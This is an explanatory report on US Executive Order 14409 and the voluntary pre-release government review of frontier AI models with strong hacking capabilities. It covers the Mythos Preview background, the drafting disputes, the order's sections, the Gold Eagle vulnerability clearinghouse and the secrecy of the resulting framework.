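# Executive Order 14409 and the voluntary government review of frontier AI models

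## Background: the Mythos model, earlier testing agreements and the drafts of the order

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on June 2, 2026. Most of its provisions concern defending government networks and repairing software flaws. Under Section 3, developers of the most capable AI models may ask the government whether a model in development has advanced hacking abilities. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other outside partners. Participation is voluntary, according to the Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The White House said that agencies finished the detailed framework by the August 1 deadline. It has kept the document private, so most of what outsiders know about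 it comes from press accounts by people whom officials briefed.

### The order's legal force and the bodies it names

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. Agencies must carry it out within the powers and budgets Congress has given them. A president can use one to set agencies' priorities and deadlines or have them draw up new programmes. An order cannot make new law, and it can place a duty on a private company only where an existing statute gives the president or an agency that power. Under the usual clauses in Order 14409, agencies must implement it "consistent with applicable law" and as funds allow, and nobody gains a right to enforce it in court. A later president can cancel an order by signing another.

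A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Companies train such models to write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks, and models that are good at programming tend to be good at hacking too. The order uses a narrower term, "covered frontier model", for a model whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that the Director of the National Security Agency determines with the help of a secret testing process, the classified benchmark. Trusted partners are organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that receive a covered model before its general release.

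The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of War, gathers foreign signals intelligence and works on cybersecurity. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is the civilian cyber defence agency. Both agencies share the main work under section 3 with the Treasury, which normally handles public finance and the banking system. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, coordinates cyber policy. Sean Cairncross held the post when the agencies wrote the framework.

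The Commerce Department has a consulting role through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its measurement and standards body. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests AI models for the government. Commerce also administers export controls, which can forbid supplying a technology to foreign persons or countries without permission.

### Voluntary testing from 2024 to May 2026

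The government had been testing unreleased models for almost two years when Trump signed the order. The practice began under President Joe Biden, whose Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, to require reports from developers whose models were trained with more than a set amount of computation. Companies had to submit the results of their internal safety tests, but the order did not have the government run independent ones. Accounts of the order often overstate it, and Axios had to correct the first version of *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* on this point.

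After Biden's order, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST. On August 29, 2024, the institute arranged for independent testing by signing a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. Each memorandum gave it access to the company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The agreements covered research on capabilities, risks and ways to reduce those risks, a broader scope than the hacking skills at issue in Order 14409.

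Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on the first day of the new term. This ended the testing and reporting requirements that, according to the law firm Linklaters, the order had placed on developers. The testing unit remained but was renamed CAISI, and it renegotiated its existing agreements to match new instructions from the Secretary of Commerce. On May 5, 2026, it announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic were already taking part, so five of the leading American developers had now agreed to let the government test models before release.

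NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also gives a rare count of CAISI's evaluations, more than 40, including some of unreleased advanced models. It does not include the models' names or the results. Developers frequently supply CAISI with versions whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, because a commercial model normally refuses to help break into a computer, and testing that meets only refusals reveals little about what the model could do for someone who got round them. Specialists from other agencies may join the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

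Rozen of Reuters found that by May 11 the Commerce Department had taken down its own announcement. Neither the department nor the White House answered a request for an explanation. NIST's copy of the text remains available. At the time, officials were arguing over which agency should lead the testing, though no source has tied the deletion to that dispute.

A voluntary review already existed when the White House began to draft one in May 2026. But according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), CAISI's staff did not necessarily have the advanced cyber expertise found in parts of the national security establishment, or access to classified information. Those gaps had mattered less before April.

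### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had decided not to release to the public. The company said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Over a few weeks, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws previously unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser.

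Three examples had already been patched. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem. In the third, the model chained together several flaws in the Linux kernel to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

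Project Glasswing was Anthropic's plan to use the model defensively before others had a comparable one. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could search their own systems for flaws. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. On June 2, it announced about 150 more participants in over 15 countries. By then, the first group had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company expected many other developers to have models of this class within six to twelve months.

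Anthropic had a commercial interest in these descriptions, so tests by outsiders carry more weight. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which had tracked the hacking skills of models since 2023, ran two kinds of test. In the first, a model had to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level versions of these tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

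The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that the simulated network had no active defenders and that a model was not penalised for actions that would normally set off alarms. This made the tests easier than attacking a well-run company. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network, but could not say whether the model would succeed against strong defences.

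The research group Epoch AI tried to estimate from all the public evidence how far Mythos Preview was above the existing trend. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index. Most of them measure exploit development, the work of turning a known flaw into a working attack. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a close rival released in the same period, was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons had rated the two models as equal, partly because testers had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the older benchmarks.

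Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is more doubtful about the model's advantage in finding flaws. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Glasswing also brought a surge of spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries in the world, had already run several AI scanners over it. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI judged that the model's practical advantage in discovery lay mostly in producing fewer false positives and better identifying which flaws were serious.

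Scepticism was common in the security industry as well. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported on May 20 that some specialists thought the wider reaction was overblown. The measurements support part of that view, since no one has shown a leap in finding flaws comparable to the one in exploiting them, and the British tests used weakly defended targets. But they don't justify treating the model as a publicity exercise, because a jump in exploit development shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack that uses it, leaving the organisations slowest to install patches most exposed. The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of infrastructure that needs help.

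### How the administration changed its position

Until then the administration had mostly treated AI safety rules as an obstacle. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in early 2025 that the future would be won "by building". The administration's relations with Anthropic were bad. Early in 2026 the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic sought to bar the use of its models in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But by early May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, the White House was preparing guidance that would let agencies bypass that designation and use Anthropic's new models.

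Officials pressed for federal agencies to have Mythos Preview so that they could look for holes in their own networks, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in April. According to press reports that Kahn cites, the White House also stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access, on national security grounds. Kahn called this an ad hoc licensing process for a single model. GPT-5.5 was nearly as capable by the British institute's tests, and OpenAI had given it to a larger group of partners without the same scrutiny. Early access for the government and a say in who else receives a model are also the two main elements of the framework in section 3 of the order.

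Mythos Preview mainly sped up work that was already under way. One of two people who described a planned security framework to Axios said that officials had been working on it before the model appeared. In April the work became more urgent, and officials who disliked regulation became more willing to consider an exception.

### From a formal vetting role to a voluntary draft

The earliest reports, on May 4 and 5, described a larger role for the government than the final order did. According to Axios' summary, The New York Times reported that the White House was weighing an order to give the government a formal role in vetting all new AI models before they reached the market. A working group of executives and officials would design the process, and a formal government review was among the options. Some officials wanted the government to have only first access to new models, without the power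 to block their release. Meanwhile, the National Cyber Director's office was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments intended to use.

At least one White House official publicly favored compulsory approval. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a system like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines before they are sold. Wiles answered on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

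Within about two weeks the plan had become voluntary. *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role*, published by Nextgov/FCW, cites several unnamed people familiar with the drafting who said the order would set up voluntary information-sharing between developers and the government, with the NSA possibly running classified tests. The remaining disagreement with industry was over how long the government would have a model before launch. *White House postpones executive order on AI*, by CNN's Gold and Holmes, cites unnamed sources who said that one version allowed up to 90 days, while some companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days. The Information also reported the request for 14 days. Neither account identifies the companies.

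In both the draft and the signed order, the government's period comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", so a longer period delays defenders as well as customers. Many news reports describe it only as a wait before public release. Counted from the announcement of Project Glasswing on April 7, 30 days would have run to May 7 and a full 90 days to July 6. Glasswing's partners found their first 10,000 serious flaws before July 6 and before Trump signed the order.

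It was also unclear whether the testers could keep up. The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who pointed out that developers had recently released six models within three months. If each had spent 90 days under review, the government would have had most of them at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein granted that a company taking part would release its models later than one that stayed out, and that officials who help choose early recipients can favour some firms over others. They still thought an order was worth these drawbacks, because without one the government would go on getting access through private channels on terms that changed from case to case.

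### Whether the 90-day draft was mandatory

Press accounts differ on whether the May draft would have made participation mandatory for companies. Quartz (2026) wrote that it would have required them to give federal officials access before release, and WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* later described the 90-day proposal similarly. Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order* reported that the plan was compulsory at first and that officials then weakened it.

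The draft leaked within days, and Gizmodo published the full text in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The draft directs agencies to design "a voluntary framework". It also contains, word for word, the signed order's clause denying any authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Gizmodo got the document from a person with knowledge of the negotiations. Its close match with the order that Trump signed twelve days after the cancelled ceremony leaves little doubt that it is genuine. CNN's sources had called the review voluntary before the leak.

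The 90-day draft was therefore voluntary, and reports that it "required" access are wrong. Compulsory review was discussed in early May, which is consistent with Engadget's sequence. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had been Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until late March and kept much of that influence afterwards. A source told Axios, for *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), that Sacks secured a voluntary framework while others pushed for a mandatory one, and that he and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pressed for the clause against licensing. If so, they won both points before May 21, because both were in the draft that Trump then refused to sign.

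### The abandoned signing

Trump was due to sign the order on the afternoon of Thursday, May 21, with technology executives in attendance. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the guests were already in the air. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," Trump told reporters, without saying which. He added that the United States was ahead of China and that the order might get in the way of that lead.

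Unnamed officials said Sacks was the person most responsible for the collapse. He had attended briefings earlier in the week and had reportedly indicated no opposition to voluntary testing. On Thursday morning, by these accounts, he called the president without White House staff knowing. According to Kahn, Politico reported that Sacks argued voluntary vetting would work as de facto licensing, because companies would not release a model without approval even though no law required it. In this account, he also argued that vetting would slow American releases and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory. Sacks had made a similar case on a podcast earlier in May. He accepted that the worries about Mythos were legitimate but said that pre-release approvals were "solving a problem that didn't really exist", since companies were already keeping such models from the public.

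Whether other technology leaders helped stop the order is disputed. The Washington Post reported last-minute calls from Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok models, and Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) also reported that both spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, and Semafor reported that their side found allies at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Musk called the story false and said he had spoken to Trump only after the decision. Meta said the same of Zuckerberg, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, a report from the news agency AFP. The timing of the two conversations remains uncertain because the claims rest on unnamed sources and Musk and Meta are interested parties.

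There were other explanations. Politico reported that some chief executives could not attend and would have sent deputies, spoiling the occasion. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was something wanted by "doomers", a dismissive word for people who fear catastrophe from AI. People in the industry had narrower complaints. One asked what expertise the Treasury had in software flaws, and whether a company that had given a model to the US government could still share it with allied countries for their own safety tests.

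The industry and Trump's party were both divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the voluntary system. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other conservatives had just signed a letter urging the president to go further than the draft and have powerful models tested and approved before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, 79% supported government testing before release.

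### The change to 30 days

Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Cairncross revived the order, according to people who spoke to WIRED. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration that their models would only grow more powerful and that the administration could not put off a decision forever. Officials worked through the weekend and met at the White House on Monday, June 1, with Sacks joining by phone. Trump approved the text that night because he was persuaded that enough of the industry would accept a 30-day window. He signed it the next day without the planned ceremony.

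Apart from small changes in wording, the signed order differs from the leaked draft only in the number of days and in routing NIST's part in the consultations through the Secretary of Commerce. The threshold for coverage, the NSA's authority over it, the selection of trusted partners and the clause against licensing are the same in both.

Sacks, who had objected to the 90 days, welcomed the shorter period on X, calling it "a game changer" because companies could now comply "without delaying new model releases". That is plausible for a developer that can hand over a nearly finished model while it completes its own tests, but less so for one that would otherwise give the model to partners as soon as it was ready. The shorter period also makes sense only if 30 days is long enough for the government to do something useful. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, questioned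 this in comments to Insurance Journal, asking what the government proposed to do with the extra month. When a researcher privately reports a software flaw, the vendor knows what to repair before the flaw becomes public, but early access to a whole model gives the government nothing so specific to act on.

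## What the order directs, section by section

The 30-day access window is one clause in a three-page order. The Federal Register text has five sections. Section 1 gives the purpose, section 2 assigns work on defending computer systems, section 3 covers frontier models, section 4 covers criminal prosecution, and section 5 contains the standard legal clauses.

Section 1 commits the government to hardening public and private systems, protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, and developing the country's AI capabilities. Almost all of the tasks with deadlines concern hardening systems. None deals specifically with the theft of AI technology, which Trump addressed three days later in a separate memorandum.

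Agencies had either 30 or 60 days from the signing, so the deadlines fell on July 2 and August 1, 2026.

| Section | Task | Responsible body | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Prioritise the cyber defence of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | July 2 |
| 2(b) | Prioritise the cyber defence of military information systems | Secretary of War | July 2 |
| 2(c) | Issue binding directives for civilian agencies, expand AI-enabled defensive tools and widen access to them | Homeland Security, through CISA | July 2 |
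| 2(d) | Form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Treasury, consulting the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA | July 2 |
| 2(e) | Determine whether existing grant money can support AI tools that detect software flaws | Office of Management and Budget | July 2 |
| 2(f) | Expand the US Tech Force's hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | August 1 |
| 3(a) | Develop the classified benchmark and set the threshold for coverage | Treasury; War, through the NSA; Homeland Security, through CISA | August 1 |
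| 3(b) | Design the voluntary framework with developers | The same three departments | August 1 |
| 4 | Prioritise the prosecution of computer crime that involves AI | Attorney General | No date |

### Government networks and CISA's directive

Section 2 treats national security, military and civilian networks separately because different bodies have authority over them. The interagency Committee on National Security Systems sets security rules for systems that handle intelligence, military command or classified information. The Secretary of War is responsible for the military's information systems. Both had to "prioritize" cyber defence by taking "appropriate and expeditious action". The order doesn't specify any document or measure that either had to produce, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether they complied.

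CISA had the more definite task of issuing binding operational directives, which are compulsory instructions to civilian agencies. On June 3, the day after the signing, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, promised a directive by the end of the week, Smalley reports in *CISA directive for AI executive order to be released this week*. CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on June 10, later than Andersen had promised but three weeks before the order's deadline.

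The directive requires agencies to decide which software flaws to repair first by considering whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the exploit, and how much damage a successful attack would do. Agencies have as little as three days to repair a flaw, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive Improving How Federal Agencies Prioritize the Reduction*, but they may put off low-risk repairs. In some cases they must also check whether an intruder got in before the flaw was patched. The directive combines and updates two older ones.

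CISA reasons in part that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks on unpatched systems. A patch shows where the flaw was, and a model that is good at developing exploits can work backwards from it.

Civilian agencies have 180 days to comply, according to Smith (2026) in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, so their deadline is December 7, 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, chose the same date to make its own matching rules mandatory. CISA cannot impose the directive on state governments or private companies. It "strongly encouraged" state and local partners and infrastructure operators to follow it anyway, according to the website of AFCEA, a defence technology association.

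CISA also had to help those organisations obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The deadline was July 2, a month before the agencies had to decide which models counted as covered. Andersen said on June 3 that CISA would give partners "specific artificial intelligence access" within days, but Smalley's account of the speech does not identify the partners or the models.

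### The AI cybersecurity clearinghouse and Gold Eagle

Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse, a central point for handling reports of software flaws. AI has made flaws much easier to find, so several organisations may scan the same code and send its maintainers duplicate reports and false alarms. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scanning, confirm that the flaws are real and decide which to fix first. Open-source code is especially hard to deal with because many commercial products include it without documenting it. After hackers compromised the Log4j logging tool in 2021, CISA and private companies needed months to find and fix the affected software, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

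The White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on July 14 (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026), twelve days after the deadline. But the White House (2026) said in its launch statement that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and prioritise vulnerabilities, so the agencies may have formed it before they announced it. Gold Eagle mainly coordinates, and does not order companies to fix flaws (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026).

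Officials explained the clearinghouse's process on a press call, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The search for flaws uses AI, including closed models such as Mythos, and reports come in through a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build. After validation, a team of engineers from industry and government decides which flaws are most urgent and works on the repairs. A senior White House official, speaking anonymously, said that at the launch administrators were still creating a system for the last step, passing the vulnerabilities on without leaking them.

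In July, the White House used the name Gold Eagle for the whole clearinghouse, but a CISA fact sheet of August 14 used it for "a software capability" that takes in reports, validates them and removes duplicates. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) explains that in CISA's version, Gold Eagle does the initial sorting, and reports that qualify for coordinated disclosure become cases in the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). Coordinated disclosure means telling a vendor about a flaw privately so that it can prepare a patch before the flaw becomes public. The Software Engineering Institute, which was running VINCE at the time, told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE, instead of Gold Eagle, would take in the reports and use AI to rank them for the institute's analysts (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major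 challenges*, 2026).

On September 17, CISA replaced VINCE with VINCE-NT, which it hosts and manages itself (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). The Treasury therefore leads a clearinghouse whose main disclosure system belongs to CISA. A month earlier, Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security and a longtime specialist in vulnerability disclosure, had warned that the Carnegie Mellon team could not afford enough analysts. Cybersecurity Dive reported that submissions could wait weeks or months without more funding. The new system automates part of publishing security advisories, which would help only if the delays are in publication rather than analysis.

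Specialists expected Gold Eagle to help more with patching than with coordinating scans. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that researchers around the world will go on scanning whatever they want, so a more realistic gain would be to stop government agencies from duplicating one another's scans. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the security firm Chainguard, considered the worry about false reports "a bit outdated" because organisations had become better at filtering them. Epoch AI's judgement that Mythos Preview produces fewer false positives is consistent with his view.

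Patching is still slow. The security firm Mandiant said in March that patches came an average of seven days after exploits. The government could use what it knows about hostile states and criminal groups to tell developers which flaws to fix first. It could also suggest other protections to operators who cannot patch their industrial systems.

Critics also objected to the choice of the Treasury to lead the clearinghouse. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, which helps explain the choice, but the Treasury lacks CISA's working relationships with researchers and vendors. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding-security firm Corridor, argued that Congress had already given CISA the job of raising awareness about vulnerabilities and that the administration should restore the agency's staff. He also thought the private sector was doing well enough without the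 government. Some critics have a stake in that question. Lorenc's company, for example, runs Athena, one of several new industry projects that overlap with Gold Eagle. But Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, also doubted the need for a separate clearinghouse.

Collecting unpatched flaws in one place creates a target for hackers. Moussouris raised this in August, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had made a similar point before the launch. Companies may also hesitate to contribute for other reasons. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, said industry participation could be one of the biggest challenges.

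Participation also depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some legal liability when they share information about threats. At the time of the launch, the act was due to expire in September 2026. The senior official told reporters on the press call that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the act were not renewed.

The last two tasks in section 2 are smaller. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending, had to determine whether any grant programme had money available for applicants developing advanced AI vulnerability detection. Finding that none did would fulfil that duty. The Office of Personnel Management had to expand the ways cybersecurity specialists can join the government through the US Tech Force, a recruitment programme for technologists.

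### Section 3: the benchmark and the framework

Section 3 sets an August 1 deadline for producing the classified benchmark, which sets the threshold for coverage, and the voluntary framework for early access.

The order assigns both products jointly to the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA). They must consult the White House chief of staff through the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, and the Secretary of Commerce through NIST. The NSA is commonly described as the leader of this work, though the order doesn't give it that role. The Congressional Research Service adds to the confusion by listing the NSA first for the benchmark and omitting the Treasury, which the order lists first.

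The NSA director alone decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the Department of War. The list doesn't include the Commerce Department or the Treasury, so the Treasury has no guaranteed say in the decision even though it shares responsibility for building the test used to make it.

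### Section 4: prosecuting computer crime

Section 4 tells the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or who use it during an illegal intrusion to commit another crime. The order mentions AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) in connection with unlawful access to data that someone later uses for a criminal purpose.

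Section 4 concerns people who misuse AI and puts no new duty on the companies that develop it. Prosecutors already had the laws they needed for such cases. The order cites three sections of the federal criminal code: section 1028, on identity fraud; section 1030, the main federal statute against hacking; and section 1343, on wire fraud (fraud by electronic communication). The order adds no offence and raises no penalty, but it can change how the Justice Department uses its investigators and lawyers.

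### Missing money and definitions

The order provides no new money, so agencies depend on funds that Congress has already approved or approves later. The only cost it expressly assigns is its own publication, which the Department of War pays for. The White House likewise said Gold Eagle used the government's existing authorities and resources.

The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had made no specific request for the clearinghouse in its budget for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. It was also unclear who would pay for the expanded tools and services for state and local governments. These parts of section 2 are the most likely to need continuing funds, because somebody has to review the reports and help small organisations use the tools. Running a national service for hospitals and utilities with an agency's existing staff is much harder than issuing a directive.

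The order defines "covered frontier model" only by reference to a threshold that the agencies had yet to set. It also does not specify what resources the benchmark would need or how the agencies should divide the technical work. The Congressional Research Service published its analysis on July 9, before Gold Eagle launched and before the section 3 deadline, so it describes the order's text, not what the agencies later did.

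### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

On June 5, three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum on the use of AI by the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. The White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026) does not mention Order 14409, but the Congressional Research Service describes part of it as supporting the order's objectives, and the two documents complement each other in several places.

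The memorandum's clearest connection to the order is the protection of AI technology, which section 1 of the order names as an aim. The memorandum gave the Departments of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with willing companies through the NSA's AI Security Center. One purpose is to prevent malicious distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, help vet employees, run joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems, and improve the security of data centres. If a developer takes part in the framework, the NSA could therefore both examine its model and help protect it.

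The memorandum also required standard methods for testing and evaluating AI in national security by the same date. The Secretary of War, through the NSA Director, and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit them to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. All of these officials except the Director of National Intelligence have a named role in section 3. The methods help agencies judge whether a system is fit for their own use, whereas the classified benchmark measures how dangerous a model's hacking skills are.

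Much of the memorandum concerns buying AI. It directs agencies to obtain the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers, and to ensure that no company can disable or alter a system the military relies on without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements" and the sharing of threat intelligence. These exceptions seem to let the government keep testing a developer's models after cancelling its other contracts. That situation could realistically arise, given the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

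## How the framework was written and why it is not public

The order directed the three departments in charge of the framework to design it "with AI developers", so officials had to negotiate its terms with some of the companies whose models they would review. The order neither requires nor forbids the departments to publish the framework.

### The July talks and the draft

The first reports of the talks appeared a month after the signing. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Financial Times story that an announcement could come within a week. The standards would reportedly set benchmarks and timelines for advanced models and clarify who could use them in the United States and abroad. That week passed without an announcement. On July 29, three days before the deadline, the government was reportedly close to a final version (Hess, 2026,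 *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). It was still unclear how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model, and whether the arrangement was truly voluntary.

Developers were already giving the government early access to models. Google said on July 21 that it had done so with 3.5 Flash Cyber (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Semafor reported that the framework would probably mirror these existing evaluations.

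OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave the administration feedback on a draft before the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Unnamed sources later told Axios that industry had sent back "red lines", or marked-up edits (*Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026). Neither report describes the edits or how many officials accepted, so it's impossible to tell how far the three companies shaped the terms.

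### Completion and the August 4 meeting

On Monday, August 3, a White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline" and that talks with industry about next steps were under way. The official said the administration was dealing with "many more" companies than the three that had commented on the draft. The official would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. A White House official also confirmed to CBS News that the framework was complete (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

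Evidence from a lawsuit supports the official's claim. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that in October the government listed a seven-page Word file called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, among the records it was withholding. On August 4, Forlini had called the text a "current draft" and thought it unclear whether officials had finished it. Both accounts may be accurate, because officials could have met the deadline with a text they expected to revise. Sources told the Daily Signal that the framework would keep changing as the technology developed.

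The White House presented the framework to companies on Tuesday, August 4, at meetings that Axios' sources described as staff-level. No published account gives a full guest list. Forlini's sources named Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with "a variety of smaller companies". Google also attended, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). But a source quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Axios refers to several meetings, so some of the smaller companies may have attended one without seeing the text.

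Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI models and is also a leading American developer of open-weight models, which the framework reportedly leaves out. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before. The meetings covered open models, according to sources who gave Axios no further details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*).

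Attendees could read the document but could not scan or photograph it, according to Axios' sources, and the companies have since relied largely on memory. This makes press accounts of the framework less reliable. They are probably right on broad points that several people agree on, such as the exclusion of open-weight models, but less dependable on exact wording, which matters most to a company deciding whether its model qualifies.

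It's also uncertain how much of the text the companies had seen beforehand. On the morning of August 4, Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen details of the framework. This appears to contradict Axios' account of the edits. The most likely explanation is that three of them had read an earlier draft but not the version dated July 31.

Nolan wrote that the companies at the meeting "agreed to the proposed arrangement". The other accounts describe only a briefing or a preview, and the White House official had said that next steps were still under discussion. Without a named company or a signed document, Nolan's sentence is weak evidence that any company had formally joined.

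Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that officials at the same meeting told companies they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework. The invitations had also mentioned a related event without describing it. In Forlini's account, the attendees suggested the public event. No known report shows that it took place, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that the text was still unpublished on September 10.

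### What the order makes secret and what officials chose to withhold

The benchmark is classified because Section 3(a) of the order calls for "a classified benchmarking process"; the officials who built it had no choice about this. The threshold the benchmark sets is also classified, according to Axios, and the government will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Publishing the framework would not necessarily reveal the threshold, though many complaints about the review's secrecy treat the two together.

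Section 3(b) has no such language about the framework. Asked about it on August 3, the White House official told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The remark implies that the framework was unclassified, and most later critics took it that way. The government's position in court since October is harder to reconcile with that remark.

The order does not say whether the framework should be published. The administration decided not to publish it, so it could reverse that decision without amending the order. Three unnamed sources described the decision to Axios, and people familiar with the August 4 meeting told Semafor that officials had announced it to the companies there.

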